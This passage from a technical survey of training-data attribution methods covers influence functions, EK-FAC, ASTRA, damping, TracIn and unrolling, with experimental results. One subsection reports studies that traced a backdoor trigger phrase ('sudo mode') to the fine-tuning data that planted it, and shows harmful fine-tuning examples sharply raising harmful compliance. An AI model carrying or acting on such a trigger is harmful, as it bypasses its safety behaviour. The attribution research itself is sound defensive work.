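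The software can compute a layer's share of the score without building each training gradient in full. In a language model, the layer's gradient is the sum of $g_t a_t^\top$ over the tokens $t$, so its share of the score is the sum of $g_t^\top X a_t$. Computing $X a_t$ takes as much arithmetic as computing $W a_t$ in the forward pass. The individual terms also show how much each token contributed.

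These savings depend on independence assumptions. Both methods set the curvature between layers to zero. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ in the small network belong to different layers, the off-diagonal entries of $G$ are set to zero. Raising one weight while lowering the other leaves the output unchanged to first order, so the true $G$ has no curvature in that direction, but the layer-by-layer version has a curvature of 0.25.

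K-FAC also assumes that a layer's inputs are independent of its output gradients. For example, in a layer with one input and one output, suppose half the examples have $a = g = 2$ and the other half have $a = g = 0$. The averages of $a^2$ and $g^2$ are both 2, so K-FAC estimates a curvature of 4. The true value is the average of $a^2 g^2$, which is 8. If instead half the examples had $a = 2$ and $g = 0$, and the other half had $a = 0$ and $g = 2$, K-FAC would still estimate 4, but the true value would be 0. The table $\Lambda$ in EK-FAC corrects both cases. In a larger layer, it corrects the curvature along the directions that K-FAC chose, but those directions can be wrong. For convolutional layers, both methods also assume that gradients at different positions in the image are uncorrelated.

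EK-FAC made influence estimates practical for language models, and Grosse and colleagues used it in 2023 on a model with 52 billion parameters.

### What each approximation loses

A better approximation of the Hessian does not necessarily improve attribution, since deep networks violate the formula's other assumptions. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Better Hessians Matter*, using networks small enough to use the exact Hessian. They trained the networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and retrained 5,000 models per setting to compute the LDS. They measured an approximation's error by applying its inverse to a gradient, applying the true Hessian to the result, and checking how far this was from the original gradient.

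More accurate curvature gave better scores. The exact Hessian did about as well as Gauss–Newton or better, and after these came Gauss–Newton with layers treated separately, EK-FAC and K-FAC, in that order. The table breaks down the total loss in quality between the exact Hessian and K-FAC for a network with eight layers of 16 units.

| Approximation added | Share of error, 10 epochs | Share of LDS loss, 10 epochs | Share of error, 1,000 epochs | Share of LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
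|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss–Newton | 3.5% | 71.6% | 0.04% | 5.2% |
| Separate layers | 6.7% | 13.1% | 8.3% | 47.0% |
| EK-FAC | 29.6% | −2.3% | 50.7% | 8.7% |
| K-FAC | 60.2% | 17.6% | 41.0% | 39.2% |

Hong and colleagues attribute most of both the error and the drop in attribution quality to the eigenvalues that K-FAC gets wrong. Their results support this for the error in most settings, but those eigenvalues always account for less than half of the drop in LDS. After ten epochs (passes over the training set), the Gauss–Newton approximation caused by far the largest drop, although it added little error by their measure. This matters for language models, which usually stop training well before they reach a minimum. Still, these networks were tiny, and the experiment discarded eigenvalues smaller than $10^{-4}$ in magnitude instead of using damping, which may have changed how the approximations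 compared.

### ASTRA

EK-FAC is fast, but more computing does not make its answer more accurate. LiSSA can get as close as we like to the damped Gauss–Newton solution, but slowly. *ASTRA*, the method that Wang, Nguyen and colleagues introduced, combines the two. With $P$ for the EK-FAC matrix, $G_j$ for the Gauss–Newton matrix on a fresh batch and $\tilde\lambda$ for a second damping constant, it repeats

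$$x_{j+1} = x_j - \alpha\,(P + \tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\left[(G_j + \lambda I)\,x_j - \nabla f_q\right].$$

The bracketed term is the amount by which the current answer fails to solve the equation. LiSSA subtracts a multiple of this error directly, so the answer improves slowly in flat directions. ASTRA first divides the error by EK-FAC's estimate of the curvature, which lengthens the steps in those directions. ASTRA starts from the EK-FAC answer. Errors in $P$ affect how fast it converges but not the solution it converges to.

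In most tests, ASTRA converged in fewer than 200 steps. One step size worked for ASTRA on all four tasks in the step-by-step solver comparison, while the best step size for LiSSA ranged from 0.01 to 1. Influence functions with ASTRA had an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging scores over several trained models often raised it to 0.6. The largest gain was on a convolutional image classifier, where the LDS was 0.25 with EK-FAC and 0.6 with averaged ASTRA scores. The tests covered small networks and GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Getting the reference results for GPT-2 required fine-tuning it 1,000 times.

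Accurate solving removes only one source of error. In a separate GPT-2 test in *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) measured an LDS of 0.257 for EK-FAC and 0.983 for a method that differentiates through the actual training run.

### Damping

Damping makes the Hessian invertible, but it also changes the scores. It divides the component of a gradient along each eigenvector by $\sigma + \lambda$ instead of the eigenvalue $\sigma$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the multiplier for a direction with $\sigma = 1$ hardly changes, while the multiplier for a direction with $\sigma = 0.001$ falls from 1,000 to 91. When $\lambda$ is much larger than every eigenvalue, all directions get nearly the same multiplier, so the ranking matches plain gradient similarity, the simplest of the three curvature choices that *Under the Influence* compares. In Li and colleagues' linear classifier, the rankings at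 the two extremes of damping were almost unrelated, so the choice of $\lambda$ can determine which training examples rank highest.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much hyperparameters matter in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*. Raising the damping for conjugate gradient from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-2}$ tripled its linear datamodeling score (LDS). No damping value was best in every case, and choosing one by its LDS would require retraining.

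More damping can make influence estimates worse, because flat directions carry information. In the ASTRA experiments, which restricted the estimates to directions with eigenvalues above various thresholds, leaving out the flatter directions lowered the LDS. The quality of the solver is a likely reason for the difference. Dividing by a tiny eigenvalue magnifies any error in that direction, so a more accurate solver can use lighter damping. The conjugate gradient runs stopped after only ten steps by default.

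Wang, Deng and colleagues also propose a way to choose $\lambda$ without retraining. Let $F$ be the empirical Fisher matrix, the average of $\nabla\ell\,\nabla\ell^\top$ over the training examples, which stands in for the Hessian here. For a query, compute

$$t_k = \nabla f_q^\top (F + \lambda I)^{-k} F\, \nabla f_q \quad (k = 1, 2, 3), \qquad \xi = \frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1 t_3}}.$$

The indicator $\xi$ lies between 0 and 1, and approaches 1 when the damping $\lambda$ is much larger than every eigenvalue. The rule is to average $\xi$ over some test queries and pick the $\lambda$ that brings the average closest to 0.5. In six settings, including an image classifier and a music generator, this rule gave much better scores than no damping and often came close to the best value. Setting $\lambda$ at a fixed percentile of the eigenvalues was less reliable.

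The theory behind the rule gives a condition under which more damping still helps, but half of that condition depends on retrained models. The rule replaces that half with the constant 0.5 because it worked in tests, where 0.4 and 0.6 did about as well. There is no comparable evidence for the rule on models with billions of parameters. Software often uses a simpler default, such as 0.1 times each layer's mean eigenvalue.

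### What current software can handle

Kronfluence and Bergson are open-source libraries that run EK-FAC with full-size factors. *DATTRI-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, September 2026) compares them with a new library, dattri-LLM, on Qwen language models. Each run used four Nvidia H200 processors, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, and scored 512 training sequences of 512 tokens. The table gives sequences per second for EK-FAC.

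| Parameters | dattri-LLM | Bergson | Kronfluence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 337 | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| 3 billion | 116 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 7 billion | 83.9 | 0.5 | out of memory |
| 32 billion | 16.1 | out of memory | out of memory |
| 110 billion | 5.6 | out of memory | out of memory |

Much of this gap comes from compression. In these runs, dattri-LLM used random projection to shrink each layer's inputs and output gradients to 64 numbers each, so its factors were 64 × 64. It was about 2.3 times as fast at 32 billion parameters as LogIX, a library that compresses in the same way.

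Liu and colleagues measured how compression affects accuracy for models of up to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model briefly on 512 short passages, removed 50 of them one at a time, and compared EK-FAC scores with the actual changes in loss on 64 queries. For OLMo-3-7B, full-size EK-FAC took 57 minutes on one Nvidia B200 processor and reached a rank correlation of 0.40. The compressed version took about two minutes and reached 0.30. On GPT-2, compression did not lower the correlation, which was 0.70 with compression and 0.66 without.

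At 110 billion parameters, the benchmark measures only speed. The rate of 5.6 sequences per second is about 2,900 tokens per second, so scoring a billion tokens would take four days on the same hardware, and a trillion tokens would take about 11 years. Longer runs should process tokens somewhat faster, since the measured rate includes the time spent fitting the curvature, which is done only once.

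## Why influence estimates fail in deep networks

Koh and Liang's 2,616-parameter convolutional network was one of the few deep networks for which researchers had shown that influence estimates matched the results of retraining. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) ran similar tests on larger networks and found that the estimates often did not match.

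### Tests on larger image classifiers

The first experiments used Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, and a network small enough that its Hessian could be computed exactly. The actual effect of a training example was measured by deleting it and continuing to train from the finished parameters. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. An approximate solver did only slightly worse than the exact inverse, so the solver could not explain these failures.

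The next tests used handwritten digits (MNIST) and small color photographs (CIFAR-10). For each network, Basu and colleagues took the test image with the highest loss and one with the median loss, and compared influence estimates with retraining results for the 40 most influential training images. The table gives rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay, roughly from shallowest to deepest.

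| Network | Digits, highest loss | Digits, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The choice of test image mattered even for the small convolutional network, where correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92. Weight decay had no consistent effect. Removing it lowered the correlation for every network on digits but raised ResNet18's correlation on CIFAR-10 from 0.42 to 0.69.

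On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, correlations for two test images were below 0.15. The reference for these correlations was itself suspect, because when Basu and colleagues gave the network two more passes over the complete training set, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. A change that large can hide the effect of deleting one of the 1.2 million images. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined the validation procedures because the cause of the fragility was still unclear.

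### Five sources of disagreement

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) start from leave-one-out retraining and change one thing at a time until they reach the influence estimate. Each change contributes part of the disagreement between the two.

The *warm-start gap* is the difference between the results of retraining from the finished parameters (a warm start) and retraining from the original starting values. For example, suppose a model that predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is trained on input $(1,0)$ with target 1 and input $(1,1)$ with target 3. Only the weights $(1,2)$ fit both examples. If we delete the first, any weights that sum to 3 will fit. A warm start stays at $(1,2)$, while gradient descent from $(0,0)$ ends at $(1.5, 1.5)$ and predicts 1.5 for the deleted input. The influence estimate is zero because the original model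 fits the deleted example perfectly, so its loss gradient there is zero. This estimate is correct for the warm start but wrong for retraining from scratch.

The *proximity gap* comes from damping, which acts as a penalty on moving away from the finished parameters.

The *non-convergence gap* arises when training stops early. In the three-point regression, suppose training stops at a slope of 1.1 instead of 1.214. If we then delete the point $(1,1)$ and train to the end, the slope rises by 0.131. But 0.114 of that rise comes from finishing the training, and would have happened even if we had kept all three points.

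The last two parts are *linearization error*, from extrapolating the initial rate of change, and *solver error*, from approximating the inverse.

Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and measured each part by how much it changed a network's outputs on the training set. They tested logistic regression, fully connected and convolutional networks, an autoencoder and a two-layer language model. In logistic regression, all five parts were small. In the neural networks, the first three parts were the largest, and linearization and solver error were usually at least ten times smaller. Non-convergence was the largest part for the language model, which trained for only ten epochs.

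These results partly conflict with earlier ones from Basu and colleagues, who found that warm starts gave nearly the same results as retraining from scratch and that depth mattered a great deal. Bae and colleagues found a large warm-start gap and no strong relation to depth.

### The proximal Bregman response function

If the three gaps cause most of the disagreement, influence functions may accurately estimate something other than retraining. Bae and colleagues define this quantity as the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). It gives the parameters we would reach by changing the weight of one example while keeping the parameters and the predictions on the training set close to those of the finished model.

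Let $\theta^s$ be the finished parameters, whether or not training converged, and $u_i(\theta)$ the outputs on example $i$. Write $\ell_i(u)$ for the loss as a function of those outputs, and assume it is convex. The *Bregman divergence* measures how far new outputs $u$ have moved from the old outputs $u^s$:

$$D_i(u,u^s) = \ell_i(u) - \ell_i(u^s) - \nabla\ell_i(u^s)^\top(u-u^s).$$

For the squared loss $\tfrac12(u-y)^2$, this is just $\tfrac12(u-u^s)^2$. The true label drops out, and the model's old prediction takes its place as the target. The PBRF for example $k$ is

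$$\theta_k(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(u_i(\theta),u_i(\theta^s)\big) + \epsilon\,\ell(z_k;\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2,$$

where $\epsilon = -1/n$ again stands for deletion.

At $\epsilon = 0$, the remaining terms are never negative and all equal zero at $\theta^s$, so the finished model is an exact minimum even if training stopped early. The second derivatives at that point are also simple. The part of the Hessian that the Gauss–Newton matrix leaves out is proportional to the slope of the loss with respect to the outputs, and the slope of $D_i$ is zero at $u^s$. The Hessian of the whole objective is therefore exactly $G + \lambda I$, and

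$$\frac{d\theta_k}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = -(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z_k;\theta^s).$$

This is the damped influence formula that researchers already used for neural networks. It is the exact derivative of the PBRF, so the two differ only by linearization and solver error. In the regression that stopped at a slope of 1.1, deleting $(1,1)$ raises the slope by 0.0077 under the undamped PBRF, compared with an influence estimate of 0.0071.

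Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates on digits with retraining and with the PBRF. The table gives rank correlations for the change in test loss.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

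Each network had only 20 deletions, so the individual figures are rough. The deleted examples were also chosen at random rather than for high influence, which probably makes the retraining columns look worse than they would in Basu and colleagues' tests. Even so, the retraining columns clearly differ from the PBRF column.

### When the substitute is good enough

Agreement with the PBRF shows that the calculation is accurate, but it doesn't show that the PBRF is useful. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF serves many of the original purposes, such as finding mislabeled examples or designing data-poisoning attacks. Those tasks concern one existing model. An engineer looking for labeling errors can check the 50 highest-ranked examples herself, so the ranking doesn't need to predict what a new training run would do. Bae and colleagues also argue that ignoring the effect of extra training is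 an advantage, since nobody who deletes an example wants to measure that effect.

The substitute is much less useful for decisions about retraining. Someone who wants to know whether a new model would still repeat a falsehood if certain documents were left out of its training data needs to know the effect of retraining from scratch. So does a creator who claims that a model could not imitate her work without having trained on it.

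Memorized examples show the difference most sharply. When $\epsilon = -1/n$, the two terms for the deleted example combine into

$$\tfrac1n\left[D_k(u_k,u_k^s) - \ell_k(u_k)\right] = -\tfrac1n\,\nabla\ell_k(u_k^s)^\top u_k + \text{constant}.$$

If the model fits the example almost perfectly, $\nabla\ell_k(u_k^s)$ is close to zero and the PBRF hardly moves, even though a model trained from scratch without the example might get that example completely wrong.

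Despite this limit, Grosse and colleagues used the PBRF as their target for large language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). *Steering by Influence* (2026) still uses it to justify the damped Gauss–Newton formula.

### The case against influence functions in language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions mostly fail on these models. They fine-tuned two open models of about 7 billion parameters, Llama-2 and Mistral, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. They then compared two influence methods, LiSSA and the faster DataInf, with gradient similarity and with representation similarity, which matches examples by the model's internal activations.

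One task was to trace harmful answers back to harmful fine-tuning examples. Another was to match test questions with training examples of the same class, such as an emotion or a type of arithmetic. The last was to find examples with a planted *backdoor*, a trigger phrase such as "sudo mode" that makes the model comply with harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of Llama-2 queries for which the top-ranked training example belonged to the expected group.

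| Task | Gradient similarity | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 20 of 40 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful examples, 20 of 250 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotion, 5 classes | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Grammar, 10 classes | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic, 10 classes | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Backdoor, 1 trigger | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
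| Backdoor, 5 triggers | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

These tests do not measure whether the expected group caused the model's behavior. Training examples of the same class resemble the query, so the tests favor methods that measure resemblance. This objection is strong for the emotion and grammar tasks, though models fine-tuned on the examples that representation similarity selected also did better there. It is weaker for the harmful examples. Llama-2 complied with 0.48% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on benign data alone, and with 90.48% when the data included the 20 harmful examples. Those examples clearly caused the behavior as a group, yet gradient similarity and LiSSA ranked one of them first far less often than the 8% expected by chance.

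Li and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that damping makes the inverse Hessian nearly a multiple of the identity matrix, which fits the close match between LiSSA and gradient similarity. They derive this from the Hessian's low rank, but low rank alone doesn't imply it. If an eigenvalue is 1 and the damping is 0.1, the damped inverse in that direction is 0.91, while their approximation gives 10. Heavy damping or a solver that stops too early could also make LiSSA match gradient similarity. The second explanation is that it's hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged, which is the non-convergence problem again.

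They regard the third reason, that changes in parameters may not reflect changes in behavior, as the most fundamental. Fine-tuning on harmful data and on benign data moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but had very different effects on safety. However, the influence formula multiplies the parameter change itself, not its length, by the query's gradient, so two changes of equal length can have opposite effects on the output.

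Later experiments also count against the conclusion that influence estimates fail in general. In the DATTRI-LLM tests, EK-FAC scores for OLMo-3 partly matched the measured effects of deleting passages, and with Qwen3-8B, how well attribution worked depended on the behavior chosen. The 2024 results therefore show that particular solvers failed in LoRA fine-tuning with the loss as the behavior. They are still a serious warning, because many users would choose that setup.

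### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse Hessian by replacing the single trained model with a cloud of nearby models. Parameters with a low training loss get more probability, and a penalty of strength $\gamma$ keeps the cloud near $\theta^s$:

$$p_\beta(\theta) \propto \exp\left(-\sum_i \beta_i\,\ell(z_i;\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2\right).$$

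Each $\beta_i$ is the weight of one training example, normally 1. The *Bayesian influence function* is the rate at which the query's average output over the cloud changes with $\beta_k$. Differentiating the average gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[f_q]}{\partial\beta_k}\bigg|_{\beta=1} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell(z_k;\theta),\,f_q(\theta)\big).$$

If the losses on the training example and the query are positively correlated across the cloud, giving the example more weight lowers both. When the cloud is close to a Gaussian around a minimum, the leading term of this formula is the damped influence function, with $\gamma$ as the damping. The covariance also includes higher-order effects and is defined even when the Hessian is not invertible.

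To estimate it, the method starts several copies of the model at $\theta^s$. It moves each copy in small steps against the gradient of the loss on a random batch, adding random noise and a pull back toward $\theta^s$. At each step it records the loss on every candidate training example and every query, and at the end it computes the covariances.

Kreer and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 2 million parameters, retraining it 100 times on random subsets and repeating the experiment with five seeds. The Bayesian scores performed about as well as EK-FAC on the linear datamodeling score (LDS), slightly better on small datasets and slightly worse on large ones. Both beat gradient similarity and a single-model version of TRAK. The LDS varied substantially between seeds, which may reflect training noise in the retrained models used as the target as much as the methods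 themselves.

The result for language was worse. On a fine-tuned Pythia model with 14 million parameters, the LDS was 0.110 for the Bayesian method, 0.198 for gradient similarity and 0.221 for EK-FAC. The Bayesian score was the best found in a wide search over settings. Kreer and colleagues blame the sampling, and they don't yet have a principled way to choose the step size, the strength of the pull toward the trained parameters or the effective amount of data. In the image experiment, they set the effective amount of data to 200, although the training set had 47,500 images. These settings define the cloud of sampled parameters, so changing them changes the quantity being estimated as well as the accuracy of the estimate.

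Which method is faster depends on the model and the amount of data. EK-FAC was about five times faster on the small image classifier. On Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, with 400 training sequences and 18 queries, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster at the largest sizes, because EK-FAC first had to fit its curvature factors. The Bayesian method's advantage shrinks with more data, since it runs the model on all candidates and all queries at every sampling step. According to the conference slides for *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* (2026), the method can handle up to 50 million tokens and models of up to about 3 billion parameters.

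Sampling requires neither a matrix inverse nor a converged model, but the samples still lie around one trained model, so the warm-start gap remains. Unrolling instead traces the effect of a change in the data through the training run.

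## Gradient similarity and methods that follow the training run

Training consists of many small steps, and the effect of a single step is easy to estimate. Suppose a model takes one gradient step on training example $z_k$ with *learning rate* $\eta$, the number that scales each step. The parameters move by $-\eta\,\nabla\ell(z_k;\theta)$. If $f_q$ is the loss on the query, it changes by approximately

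$$f_q\big(\theta-\eta\,\nabla\ell(z_k;\theta)\big)-f_q(\theta)\;\approx\;-\eta\,\nabla f_q(\theta)^\top\nabla\ell(z_k;\theta).$$

The step lowers the query's loss when the two gradients point in similar directions, which makes their dot product positive, and raises it when they point in opposing directions.

The regression $y = wx$ shows how accurate the estimate is. At $w = 0$, the query $(4,4)$ has a loss of 8. A step on the point $(2,2)$ with $\eta = 0.01$ lowers that loss by 0.63, and the dot-product estimate is 0.64. A step on $(3,4)$ moves $w$ three times as far and lowers the loss by 1.80, compared with an estimate of 1.92.

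### TracIn

*TracIn*, introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020), adds up these single-step effects over a whole training run. In its ideal form, each step uses one training example, and the method credits that example with the query's loss before the step minus the loss after it. The scores of all the training examples then add up to the total fall in the query's loss over training.

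Real training uses batches, and there is no obvious way to divide the actual change in loss among the examples in a batch. The first-order estimate does divide, because the batch gradient is an average of the examples' gradients. With $b$ examples per batch, the score is

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(q,k)=\frac1b\sum_{t:\,z_k\in B_t}\eta_t\,\nabla f_q(\theta_t)^\top\nabla\ell(z_k;\theta_t),$$

where $B_t$ is the batch at step $t$. A positive score marks a helpful example, the opposite of the sign convention for $\mathcal{I}(q,k)$. On a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters, the estimated and actual changes in loss at individual steps had a correlation of 0.978.

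This formula needs the parameters at every step. The practical version uses a few checkpoints $\theta_c$ and evaluates every training example at each one:

$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(q,k)=\sum_{c}\eta_c\,\nabla f_q(\theta_c)^\top\nabla\ell(z_k;\theta_c).$$

Using checkpoints gives two identical training examples the same score, whereas the step-by-step formula almost certainly gives them different scores because the model trains on them at different steps. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, consider the equal scores an advantage of checkpoints, since identical examples have the same influence on average over random training orders.

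TracIn computes one gradient per training example per checkpoint. Random projection can compress the gradients into short vectors, which a search index can match against new queries. For ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images, Pruthi and colleagues used three checkpoints and only the last layer, and stored 1,472 numbers per gradient.

*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) reports that many users keep only the last checkpoint, a shortcut known as GradDot. The last checkpoint is often a poor choice because gradients become small once the loss has flattened. In the digit experiment, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the final one. On CIFAR-10, the 30th checkpoint exposed more mislabeled deer and frogs, while the 150th exposed more mislabeled trucks, probably because the network learned those classes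 at different times.

The main test of TracIn was finding wrong labels. Pruthi and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images the incorrect label that a trained network rated most likely, then ranked all images by self-influence. The top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions and for representer points, a method that splits a prediction among training examples. All three methods used only the last layer. TracIn's self-influence is a weighted sum of squared gradient lengths, so this result shows that mislabeled images have large gradients during training. It is weak evidence of how well TracIn links one example to another.

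### Large gradients and cosine similarity

Large gradients distort the ranking when the query is a different example from the training example. The dot product depends on the lengths of the two gradients as well as the angle between them, so a training example that has a large gradient because the model fits it badly can rank near the top or bottom for many unrelated queries. Pruthi and colleagues had to remove misclassified training examples from their text and ImageNet results before clear patterns appeared.

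A common remedy is to divide the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients and rank by the resulting cosine. Suppose a query has gradient $(1,0)$ and two training examples have gradients $(10,30)$ and $(2,0.5)$. The dot products are 10 and 2, so the first example ranks higher. The cosines are 0.32 and 0.97, which reverses the order. A step on the second example moves the model in nearly the direction that helps the query, but it helps only a fifth as much as a step on the first. Cosine similarity is therefore better for finding related examples than for predicting the size of their effects.

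Neither version accounts for curvature, which is why single-step and inverse-Hessian rankings barely agreed in the clothing-picture classifier. Both also assume plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with Adam or AdamW. These optimizers rescale each parameter's step by its recent gradients, so the step may not follow the gradient. LESS, a method for selecting fine-tuning data, adapts the single-step score to Adam.

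Gradient similarity has an advantage over deletion when a sentence appears many times in the data. Every copy can have a leave-one-out score close to zero, but TracIn credits each copy with the reduction in loss when the model trained on it. Pruthi and colleagues argue that deletion is therefore a worse test for data with near-duplicates. In-Run Data Shapley divides credit step by step in a similar way.

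### Representer points and hidden representations

Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues introduced *representer points* in 2018. The method splits a network's logits exactly among the training examples, provided that the last layer has a penalty on large weights and has trained to its minimum. Freeze the other layers, and let $h_i$ be the vector that the last layer receives for example $i$. The logits are $u_i = Wh_i$. At the minimum of the average loss plus $\lambda\|W\|^2$, the gradient is zero:

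$$\frac1n\sum_i g_i h_i^\top+2\lambda W=0,\qquad g_i=\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial u_i}.$$

Solving for $W$ and multiplying by the query's vector $h_q$ gives

$$u_q=\sum_i-\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,g_i\,(h_i^\top h_q).$$

Each term is one example's share. It is large when the network represents the example and the query similarly and the model's output on the example is still wrong.

These shares do not measure the effect of deleting a point. In the three-point regression, a penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ gives a slope of exactly 1. The points $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$ lie on the fitted line, so their shares are zero, and the share of $(3,4)$ is the entire prediction of 4 at $x = 4$. If we refit without $(3,4)$ and keep the same total penalty, the prediction falls to 2.5 rather than zero.

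Representer points also describe a slightly different model from the original, because adding the penalty and retraining the last layer changes its weights. They leave out any influence that passes through the lower layers.

Representation similarity ranks training examples by how closely their hidden vectors match the query's. It does not use $g_i$, so it needs only a forward pass per example. In fine-tuning tests by Li and colleagues, it nearly always found the expected group, although those tests favored methods that look for resemblance. It cannot separate helpful from harmful examples. For instance, a photograph gets the same score whether its label is right or wrong. AirRep (2025) instead trains an encoder on the measured results of training models on different subsets of the data, so that similarity between the encoder's vectors reflects influence.

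### Why order matters

An early training step changes the parameters from which all later steps start, and those steps can undo or amplify its effect. A sum of dot products doesn't account for this.

Suppose a model has one parameter $w$, starting at 0, and two training examples. Example $a$ has loss $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ and pulls $w$ toward 1. Example $b$ has loss $\tfrac12(w-3)^2$ and pulls $w$ toward 3. With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.5$, each step moves $w$ half the distance to that example's target. Training on $a$ and then $b$ takes $w$ to 0.5 and then 1.75. The reverse order takes it to 1.5 and then 1.25. The table compares how far each example's own step moved $w$ with the example's effect on the final $w$, measured by skipping that step.

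| Order | Example | Immediate change in $w$ | Effect on final $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, then $b$ | $a$ | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| $a$, then $b$ | $b$ | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| $b$, then $a$ | $a$ | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| $b$, then $a$ | $b$ | 1.50 | 0.75 |

A step-by-step sum like TracIn's uses the immediate changes. These changes add up to the total movement of $w$, but they overstate the effect of whichever example came first, because the second step cancels half of it. Even the sign of $a$'s effect depends on the order, with $a$ raising $w$ when it comes first and lowering it when it comes second.

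### The unrolled derivative

*Unrolling* tracks these later effects. Give $z_k$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ in every batch that contains it, and let $\delta_t = d\theta_t/d\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$. Differentiating one step of gradient descent gives

$$\delta_{t+1}=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,\delta_t-\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\mathbb{1}[z_k\in B_t]\,\nabla\ell(z_k;\theta_t),$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch loss at step $t$, and the indicator is 1 when the batch contains $z_k$ and 0 otherwise. Applying this from the first step to the last gives

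$$\frac{d\theta_T}{d\epsilon}=-\sum_{t:\,z_k\in B_t}\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\,\nabla\ell(z_k;\theta_t).$$

The score is this vector's dot product with the query's final gradient, $\nabla f_q(\theta_T)$. Each matrix in the product carries the change through one later step. Along a direction with curvature $\sigma$, the matrix multiplies the change by $1-\eta\sigma$, which was 0.5 in the example above. The effect of early data therefore lasts longer along flat directions than along sharply curved ones. If every matrix were the identity and we took the query's gradient at step $t$ rather than at the end, the score would be TracIn's with the sign reversed.

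Influence functions are a limiting case of this formula, in which training runs forever while the curvature and the example's gradient stay fixed at their values at one point. Along a direction with curvature $\sigma$, the contributions of successive steps then form the geometric series $\eta\,[1+(1-\eta\sigma)+(1-\eta\sigma)^2+\cdots]$. With a small enough learning rate, the series converges to $1/\sigma$, the inverse Hessian's entry for that direction.

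### SGD-influence and its errors

Satoshi Hara and colleagues turned the unrolled derivative into an attribution method, *SGD-influence*, in 2019. It estimates the effect of leaving an example out of one step while keeping the rest of the run unchanged. The calculation starts with the query's gradient at the final parameters and works backward through the training steps. At each step, it takes the dot product of the current vector with the gradient of every example in the batch, then multiplies the vector by $I-\eta_tH_t$ using a Hessian-vector product. One pass backward through the run scores every training example for one query.

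The backward pass needs the parameters from every step, which takes too much memory for large models. One copy of a model with 124 million parameters takes about half a gigabyte, so storing 10,000 steps takes about 5 terabytes. Some earlier work on large models therefore unrolled only the last epoch.

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured where the errors in such scores come from. The researchers used a faster 2025 version of SGD-influence, which replaces each Hessian with an average of products of gradients. To find the true effects, they retrained models with one example left out of one step.

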